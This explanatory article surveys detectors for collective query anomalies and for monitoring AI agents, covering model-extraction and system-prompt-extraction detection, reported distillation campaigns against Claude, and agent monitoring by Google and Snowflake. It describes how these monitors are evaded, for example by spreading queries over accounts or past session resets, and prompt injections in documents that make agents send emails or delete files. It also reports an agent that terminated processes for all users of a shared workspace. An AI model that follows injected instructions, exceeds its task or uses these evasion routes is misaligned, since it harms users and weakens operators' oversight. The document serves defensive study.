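A detector that scores one prompt at a time can miss collective anomalies, which are groups of queries that are unusual only when taken together. For example, someone may send thousands of ordinary queries to copy a model by training another on its answers. Someone who wants an image classifier to mislabel a picture may submit many slightly different versions to find the boundary between two classes. A user who wants an application's secret system prompt may ask about its guidelines, then ask for the exact wording, then rephrase the request. To detect these patterns, an operator needs a baseline for how queries normally relate to each other.

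### Distances between one client's queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed an early detector of this kind for image classifiers. They assumed that an attacker has only a few real images and makes the rest by altering them, choosing alterations that reveal as much as possible about the model. Their detector, PRADA, measures how far apart the images are, regardless of what they show.

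When a client submits an image, the classifier assigns it to a class. PRADA compares the image's pixels with those of the client's stored images in the same class and records the distance to the nearest one. To save memory, it does not store the new image if that distance is unusually small.

The baseline is the shape of the distribution of distances between a client's images. In a bounded space such as a cube, the distance between two random points nearly follows a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected an ordinary client's distances to do the same. An attacker who alters images by a fixed amount produces many almost equal distances, which appear as spikes. The geometrical argument is loose, because PRADA records the distance to the nearest image, not between two random ones. The better evidence is that most of the ordinary clients Juuti and colleagues simulated produced something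 close to a bell curve.

Once it has more than 100 distances for a client, PRADA removes outliers and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test:

*W* = (Σ *a*(*i*) *x*(*i*))² / Σ (*x*(*i*) − *m*)².

Here *x*(*i*) are the distances in order of size, *m* is their mean, and *a*(*i*) are fixed weights based on what a sorted sample from a bell curve should look like. A *W* close to 1 means the distances fit a bell curve well. In a large sample, distances spread evenly over a range give about 0.95, and two equally common distances give about 0.64. PRADA raises an alert when *W* falls below the threshold.

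Juuti and colleagues ran two earlier attacks and two of their own on a classifier for handwritten digits and another for German traffic signs. They also simulated 30 ordinary clients with 6,000 queries each, split each client's queries into groups of 50, and counted each group that contained an alert as a false positive. The table shows how many queries each attacker made before PRADA raised an alert.

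| | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.87 | Traffic signs, threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack that alters real images | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Earlier attack that starts from random images | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| New attack with large alterations | 130 | missed | 440 |
| New attack that changes colours | not tested | 550 | 440 |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

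Most alerts came soon after the attacker switched from real images to altered ones. PRADA missed one attack because the attack's large alterations made the distances between queries resemble those between normal traffic sign images. A threshold of 0.94 caught that attack, but the 0.1% false alarm rate excludes a harder test that imitated a car photographing each sign 30 times as it approached. That test caused many false alarms at 0.94. The threshold therefore has to suit how customers use the model, and Juuti and colleagues suggest setting it during a trial period with only harmless queries.

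An attacker who knows how the detector works could add useless queries to restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for each useful one. It may take more, because they only chose suitable distances and did not create images to match them, and several simple ways of creating such images failed. They acknowledge that an attacker can avoid detection without the extra queries by spreading the useful ones over enough clients.

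### Copying with real images

PRADA's assumption about attackers was too narrow. KnockoffNets, a later copying method, queries the model with a large collection of real images. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a different defence, simulated this attack by sending pictures of clothing to a digit classifier and pictures of 100 kinds of object to a classifier trained to recognise ten. PRADA's test hardly distinguished these queries from harmless ones, though it still worked against attacks that alter images in controlled steps.

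The original results already suggested this, since simulated clients who sent random noise raised no alarm. PRADA doesn't consider what an image shows, so sending a picture of a shoe to a digit classifier doesn't in itself raise an alarm. A baseline of normal image content would flag the shoe immediately, but it would also flag honest customers whose images differ from the training data. Juuti and colleagues designed PRADA to avoid those false alarms.

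### Queries that extract a system prompt

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to text in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their detector, AdvGuard, converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar two queries are by the angle between their lists.

The baseline is a set of 10,000 harmless queries that mostly have little to do with each other. AdvGuard compares each one with its second-nearest neighbour and sets a similarity cut-off that about 20% of them exceed. During a session, it links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity is above the cut-off. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds a cluster of linked queries, whose score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Thirty queries linked at a similarity of 0.7 have 29 links and score 20.3,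 while a question with two follow-ups linked at the same similarity scores 1.4.

AdvGuard then applies Grubbs' test, which measures how many standard deviations the highest cluster score lies above the mean. A user who revises one paragraph forty times also produces a high score, so a neural network trained on labelled examples examines the pattern of links before AdvGuard blocks anything. This check starts only when a cluster has 30 queries. Until then, AdvGuard relies on a classifier that scores each query separately.

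Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack programs with nine times as many harmless ones, including maths problems, film reviews and general instructions. AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the hostile queries, with a false positive rate of at most 3.4%. It helped most against LeakAgent, a program that learns to write extraction queries. Two classifiers that score each query separately detected about 35% and 71% of LeakAgent's queries, while AdvGuard detected at least 94%. Against simpler attacks, the same classifiers detected 92% to 97%, and AdvGuard sometimes did slightly worse.

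In another test, two of the attack programs could adapt to AdvGuard's refusals. They recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases, compared with 73% to 95% with no defence. Two other defences were about as effective, but they need access to the system prompt or the model's answers, whereas AdvGuard needs only the incoming queries. AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per query on average.

These tests suited a detector that needs a long history. The mixed streams contained more than 9,000 queries each, so the detector had at least 900 hostile ones to link together. In the three collections of real or realistic conversations that Nayan and colleagues also used, the average conversation had between four and 12 turns, too few for the cluster check to begin. Hostile queries were also unusually common in the tests. If one query in 1,000 were hostile, only about 3% of the queries flagged by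 a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 3.4% would be hostile. When AdvGuard flags a harmless query, it also blocks the rest of the user's session.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

PRADA and AdvGuard both require the operator to know which queries came from the same person. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described campaigns in which this was the main difficulty. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and companies routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly doing it with its model Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, which would be normal for a business customer.

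One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anthropic considers such a prompt harmless alone but revealing when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The other signals it names are heavy use concentrated on a few skills, repetitive prompts, and content that would be especially valuable for training. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to identify the laboratories, and in some cases other companies had observed the same activity.

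In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported on cases up to August. The largest campaign was one that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives enough detail on three of the accused laboratories to calculate how busy the average account was:

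| Laboratory | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | almost 3 million | over 3,500 | busiest day | up to 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | ten days | about 280 |
| Moonshot | about 300,000 | 5,380 | ten days | about 6 |

Neither detector described above would have caught Moonshot's accounts. An average account sent 56 queries in ten days, fewer than PRADA needs for its test, and too few in a day for AdvGuard's cluster check. According to Infobae, Moonshot forwarded its own customers' genuine requests to Claude and showed them the answers without saying they came from Claude. Like the real images in KnockoffNets, these requests had no artificial pattern in their content. Alibaba's traffic was easier to recognise because every request contained the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

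Outsiders cannot verify most of this. The February account does not include Anthropic's definition of normal use or the number of legitimate customers its detectors flagged, and nobody can count the campaigns it missed. Most of the evidence for who was responsible is private. Anthropic also competes with these laboratories and uses its findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress, which makes the general accusation more plausible, but OpenAI is also a competitor.

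Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods have reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. The same problem affects this estimate, because Anthropic can measure only the harvesting it recognises. Some of the apparent reduction could be copying that has become better hidden.

### Requests, sessions, accounts and groups

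An operator who scores each request separately needs no history and can block a request before the model answers. Scoring a session reveals repeated rephrasing, but the user can start a new session. Scoring an account connects its sessions, but a new account has no history to compare with, and Anthropic reports that new accounts replaced the ones it banned. An account's owner also supplies all the data for its baseline, so the limits Kloft and Laskov calculated for an attacker who supplies only a small share of the data do not apply.

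Scoring a group can reveal activity that is too thinly spread to notice in any one account. Suppose copying moves each of 5,000 accounts 0.1 standard deviations away from normal. A threshold low enough to flag them individually would flag a large share of all customers. But if the accounts otherwise vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is only 1/√5,000, or about 0.014, so the group's average is about seven standard deviations from normal. If the operator pools them with 95,000 ordinary accounts, the average moves by only 0.005, or about 1.6 standard deviations. The operator therefore has to find roughly the right group before the calculation helps.

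Shared payment methods, timing and instructions can suggest that accounts belong to a group, but each has innocent explanations. A company may pay for all its employees with one card, and a popular coding tool may send the same instruction from thousands of customers' accounts. Checking more possible groups also means that more will look abnormal by chance. Attackers can also make the links harder to find. Moonshot used several types of account, and one network that resold access to Claude mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests across more than 20,000 accounts.

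Spreading queries over time has a similar effect to spreading them over accounts. AdvGuard deletes its record of a session at regular intervals, for example every 24 hours, so an attacker who sends fewer than 30 related queries between deletions never triggers the cluster check. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that these resets may give slow attacks a limited opening. They argue that attackers who spread their queries over several identities need more queries and learn less efficiently. They did not test this, because their study excludes attackers who use several accounts.

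### The cost of keeping histories

Keeping a longer history of queries would make slow attacks easier to find, but it takes more storage. PRADA needed between 1 and 30 megabytes for a client who had sent 6,000 images, which Juuti and colleagues considered reasonable for a few hundred clients. A million such clients would need 1 to 30 terabytes. Text takes less space than images, but comparing queries still takes time. AdvGuard keeps only the 20 highest-scoring clusters in a session because comparing each query with the full history took too much computation.

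The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. An operator that compares queries over several months has to keep some record of what people asked, and one that looks for groups also has to link accounts through payments and network addresses. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* mentions an X user's comment that Anthropic, by describing how it identified the laboratories, was in effect announcing how easily it can identify its users.

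The information may also leave the company. Resellers spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and other companies' cloud platforms, so no single company necessarily has the whole sequence. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. An operator can limit the exposure by storing numerical summaries instead of the text and deleting them after a fixed period. However, summaries can still reveal what a conversation was about, and deleting them sooner makes slow copying harder to detect.

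## Baselines for AI agents whose tasks keep changing

An AI agent also produces long sequences of events, but most of these events are its own actions. A user writes one request, and the agent may open files, search a database, call another company's service and send an email. An operator can record every step and still not know which steps are normal, because the next request may need completely different ones.

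### Why past behaviour is a poor guide

Software that monitors employees relies on their habits, such as predictable hours and a familiar set of applications. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* points out that an agent may legitimately work at 3 am, contact dozens of services within seconds and generate a lot of activity. The article's author works for Exabeam, a security vendor, but this point is hard to dispute.

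Working in bursts also distorts the statistics. Suppose an agent is idle for 95 hours out of 100 and makes 400 tool calls in each of the other five. Its baseline has a mean of 20 calls an hour and a standard deviation of about 87. If the alert threshold is 3 standard deviations above the mean, every hour the agent works raises an alert. If someone uses the agent to make 50 calls in an otherwise idle hour, that hour is only about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean and raises no alert.

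An agent's input includes documents, web pages and tool results as well as the user's request, so the same request can lead to different actions if a file has changed. A document may also contain a prompt injection that redirects the agent. An inline prompt check may catch the injection, but if it doesn't, the operator can detect it only from the agent's actions.

Whether an action is normal also depends on whose permissions the agent is using. *Agent identity*, from the documentation of the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, notes that an agent often opens a session while authority remains with a person. The operator needs to know who authorised the access, which agent carried it out and whether it suited the task, but may not be able to tell any of this from a log of actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes an agent and an ordinary program that ran the same script and made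 the same pattern of connections, except that they contacted different remote services, so a detector that used only behaviour would have to flag both or neither.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google introduced Agent Anomaly Detection at a conference in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. It monitors agents that companies build with Google's development kit and run on Google's platform. In September it was in private preview, so customers had to apply for access.

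Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* requires companies to turn on logging and tracing, which record each step of an agent's work, and to capture the full text of prompts and responses. Google's scanners need permission to read all of this, which may include confidential material that users gave the agent. An agent that does not meet these conditions does not appear in the list of agents that a company can choose to monitor, so the list is not a complete inventory.

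Analysis takes place in three layers:

- Statistical tests and small machine learning models scan all the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
- A language model examines those sessions, decides whether something is wrong and explains its decision in plain language.
- If a case needs closer study, a further check goes through individual tool calls and their parameters.

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. It may cause no errors and break no explicit rule. The system's first layer flags the session for the number and repetition of calls, and the language model identifies the pattern as systematic copying. The system reports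 resource exhaustion with critical severity and 95% probability, and recommends measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

Copying the whole catalogue is a collective anomaly, and it is easy to detect if it happens in a single session. Suppose the catalogue has 50,000 items and users normally make three listing calls per session, with a standard deviation of two. Copying it takes 500 calls, which is almost 250 standard deviations above the mean. But a user who spreads those calls evenly over 100 sessions is only one standard deviation above the mean in each. Whether the calls are legitimate also depends on the agent's task. If the company had asked for a stocktake, the agent would make the same 500 calls, and the language model could classify them as legitimate only if the records included the assignment.

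Reviewing only flagged sessions saves money, but the second layer cannot recover what the first one misses. If the first layer flags 70% of harmful sessions and the language model identifies 90% of those, overall recall is 63%. A session in which an agent sends one email to the wrong person may have ordinary call counts. Google Cloud says the system detects threats including prompt injection, but its overview gives no detection or false positive rates and does not explain how the first layer learns what is usual. A new agent presumably has too little history for a reliable baseline, as GATE did in its first week.

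### What happens after the event

All three layers are asynchronous. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the analysis runs outside the live workflow, so it can't stop the action it is examining. The documentation describes detection as "near real-time", although Google Cloud said "in real time" in its April announcement.

A company can add its own blocking step, in which its application retrieves the findings, compares their severity and probability with thresholds the company has set, and then blocks later tool calls or halts the agent at a later turn. This helps more when the harm takes longer. At two calls a second, copying the 50,000-item catalogue takes a little over four minutes, so a finding after one minute would protect about three-quarters of it. A finding after five minutes would be too late to protect any of the catalogue, but it could still prevent a second attempt.

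Google also offers a check that runs before the action. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes a preview feature that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with rules the company has written in plain language. A language model makes both comparisons, and a call that fails either one does not run. In Google's example, a finance agent opens a planning document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The check blocks the deletion because the user did not ask for it. Google warns that the verdicts may vary and recommends trying the policies without enforcement first. The check also does not cover streamed responses, which are sent piece by piece as they are written.

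### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Google has published an example but no error rates, while Snowflake has published a count of how often its own detector's findings were right. The detector reconstructs the order of an agent's objectives, decisions and actions, and sends suspicious cases to a separate stage for judgement. It looks mainly for people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised access. Snowflake doesn't describe a statistical baseline of past sessions, so its method differs somewhat from Google's first layer, but the reviewers also had to tell unusual work from harmful work.

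They examined 610 flagged sessions from a fixed set of internal data:

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision was about 3.4%, or one confirmed case for every 29 sessions reviewed. If all the candidates and unresolved cases were real, it would be 8%. Most of the other sessions were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The detector's stated confidence was a poor substitute for knowing what a person was authorised to do.

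This precision applies to data from one company, Snowflake, whose security testers set off false alarms because they use the same techniques as attackers. A firm whose agents mostly draft letters would have fewer of these false alarms, but perhaps also fewer real cases. Snowflake says the figures do not represent accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

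The review also can't show how many harmful sessions the detector missed, because it covered only flagged sessions. Recall was about 81% if the detector missed five harmful sessions, but under 10% if it missed 200. To find out, reviewers would have to examine unflagged sessions, which takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If one unflagged session in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no harmful sessions.

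In another post about the detector, Snowflake says that three language models independently reviewed every session in its trials, including those the detector had judged harmless, and that people examined the cases on which the models disagreed. The post does not report how many missed cases this uncovered, and people would not have seen any case that all three models misjudged in the same way.

The trials illustrate the value of context. In about 6,000 sessions from staff who test Snowflake's security, the first stage found risky activity by every tester. The second stage took account of what they were authorised to test and issued no alerts. In about 12,000 sessions from other engineers, the detector flagged three people. One case was real, as an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by programming tasks that resembled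 a search for computers on a network. However, a dishonest tester who stays within the authorised scope might also raise no alert.

Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or about 36 at most, which a small team could examine.

### What security teams report

In November 2026, Abnormal AI published a survey in which 46% of security professionals said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for agents. According to IT Brew, the survey covered 525 people in organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal AI sells software that detects unusual behaviour, including a product to control companies' AI systems, so it benefits if companies believe they have a problem with agent baselines.

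The survey answers are hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 43.6% of respondents had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, yet 87% said their organisation had mostly or fully implemented behavioural baselining. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* adds that about two in five rated themselves very or extremely effective with agents, which leaves only about one in seven in between. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human identities (the accounts that software uses) than by people, but 76% kept baselines for people's sign-ins and only about half kept them for agents.

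This may be partly because the questions covered different things. A company with good baselines for sign-ins but none for agents can truthfully say it uses baselining. Non-human identities include accounts that run the same backup every night, which are much easier to predict than an agent. Even so, respondents were judging their own work, and the survey did not test whether those who felt effective caught more problems.

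Just over half of the respondents said that it typically took at least four hours to investigate and resolve a behavioural anomaly. This figure covers all such anomalies, not only those involving agents. For agents, part of the delay may come from missing records. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team might see the network traffic but not which agent caused it. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a separate survey of more than 380 professionals by Salt Labs, part of another security vendor. Only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's whole path from instruction to outcome, and 17.5% could stop a misbehaving agent automatically.

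### Learned and declared baselines

A learned baseline describes what an agent or its user did in past sessions. A declared baseline is written before the agent starts and states what the current task and the user's permissions allow. Google's first statistical layer looks for outliers in agents' activity, while Google's tool-call check compares calls with a request and a set of rules.

| What happens | Learned baseline | Declared baseline |
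|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent send one email | Probably misses it if the agent often sends email | Flags it if the task did not call for an email |
| A user copies a catalogue through permitted calls | Flags the volume | Misses it unless the rules limit the volume |
| An intruder takes over an account and assigns tasks | May notice a change of habits | Misses it, because the intruder's own requests define what is allowed |
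| A user assigns a new kind of task | May raise a false alarm | Accepts it, if the declaration includes every tool the task needs |

An attacker can gradually shift a learned baseline if it updates on recent sessions. A declared baseline doesn't drift, but it can be wrong from the start because it is hard to predict which tools a task will need.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested both kinds of baseline on the same data. For the declared baseline, a language model received the user's request and the list of available tools, then wrote a plan listing the tools the task should need, some permitted values and any necessary order. It wrote the plan before the agent had opened any documents, so instructions hidden in them could not influence the plan. Ordinary code then checked each tool call against the plan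 in about six microseconds.

In one case, a user wanted the guest list and a summary of a networking event. The plan allowed only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contained an instruction to send an email, and the unprotected agent followed it. The check would have blocked the email and allowed the lookups.

For the learned baseline, Shavit combined recorded tasks into simulated sessions of about 51 calls for 12 users. The detector looked at 20 calls at a time and measured which tools the agent used, how varied their inputs were and how the calls were spaced. It compared these measurements with either earlier calls in the session or the user's previous sessions. When hidden instructions hijacked part of a session, the best learned baselines detected 7% to 12% of cases at a false positive rate of 5%, barely above the 5% that random flagging would detect. Using the declared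 plan as the baseline detected 76%. The learned baselines' low detection rate is to be expected, since one extra email changes the share of emails in a group of 20 calls by only about five percentage points.

The plan's results didn't show whether someone else had taken over the account or whether a user's behaviour was changing gradually. A company that worries about stolen accounts therefore still needs a learned baseline, even if a declared one works well against hidden instructions.

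The declared baseline also raised many false alarms. The full plan reduced the success rate of recorded attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. Shavit then dropped the rules about order and exempted lookups of the user's own data, because such a lookup does no harm until the agent changes or sends something. This version let 4.3% of attacks succeed and flagged 27.6% of harmless tasks. Having a second language model review the flagged calls lowered the false alarm rate to 21.1% but added about 3.6 seconds per call. A simpler defence, in which a language model chooses the permitted tools in advance, let 6.5% of attacks succeed without making the agent worse at harmless tasks, so it would suit many companies better.

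Shavit works for Silverfort, a security company. The results come from replaying the logs of an agent based on a 2024 model. In a small live test with a current agent, every attack failed even without the defence, so the test could not show whether the plan prevents attacks. None of the attacks was adapted to evade the plan.

Other evidence on learned baselines comes mainly from artificial anomalies. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic tests for a small neural network that examines a sequence of steps in 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for inline use. Language models acting as judges scored up to 0.95 but took more than half a second. *TrajAD* (2026), however, found that general-purpose language models struggled to tell abnormal sequences from normal ones. It also reports a shortage of datasets that contain both, and it creates its abnormal examples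 by altering correct ones. Artificial errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, so neither result indicates how Google's reviewing model would perform. No independent test of Google's or Snowflake's detector appears to be available.

### Declaring a new baseline for each task

A declared baseline also goes out of date, much faster than Meta's or the insurer's, because it no longer applies once the user asks for something else. *ActGov* (2026) measured this with rules that a language model had generated from one set of tasks. In the test, an agent completed 76.7% of harmless tasks without rules, 60% with rules made for that kind of task, and 10% with rules made for a different set.

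Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found much the same within a single session. These university researchers tested Progent, another team's system that turns a user's request into a list of permitted tools and values. The agent completed 12% of later tasks when Progent kept the list from the first request, and 68% when it wrote a new list for each request.

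An attacker can exploit the rewriting of the list, because it depends on the system correctly identifying which words are the user's. When a conversation becomes too long, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary written by a language model. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and in every case the software inserted the summary as though the user had written it. If a summary includes text from a document that somebody else controls, that text can then influence what the agent is allowed to do. This resembles poisoning, except that the attacker changes a declaration instead of past data.

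A better summary cannot fully solve the problem. Fei and colleagues prove that if a forged record looks exactly like a legitimate one, a system that has only the text must accept both equally often. They instead keep the user's own messages unchanged, attach a cryptographic code that proves where they came from, and derive permissions only from those messages. The agent can still use the summary for its work. In 40 attacked sessions with this protection, no action by the attacker succeeded while the agent was using the summary. But if the user leaves a detail to a document, such as the account number on an invoice, the system still needs a way to verify who wrote the document.
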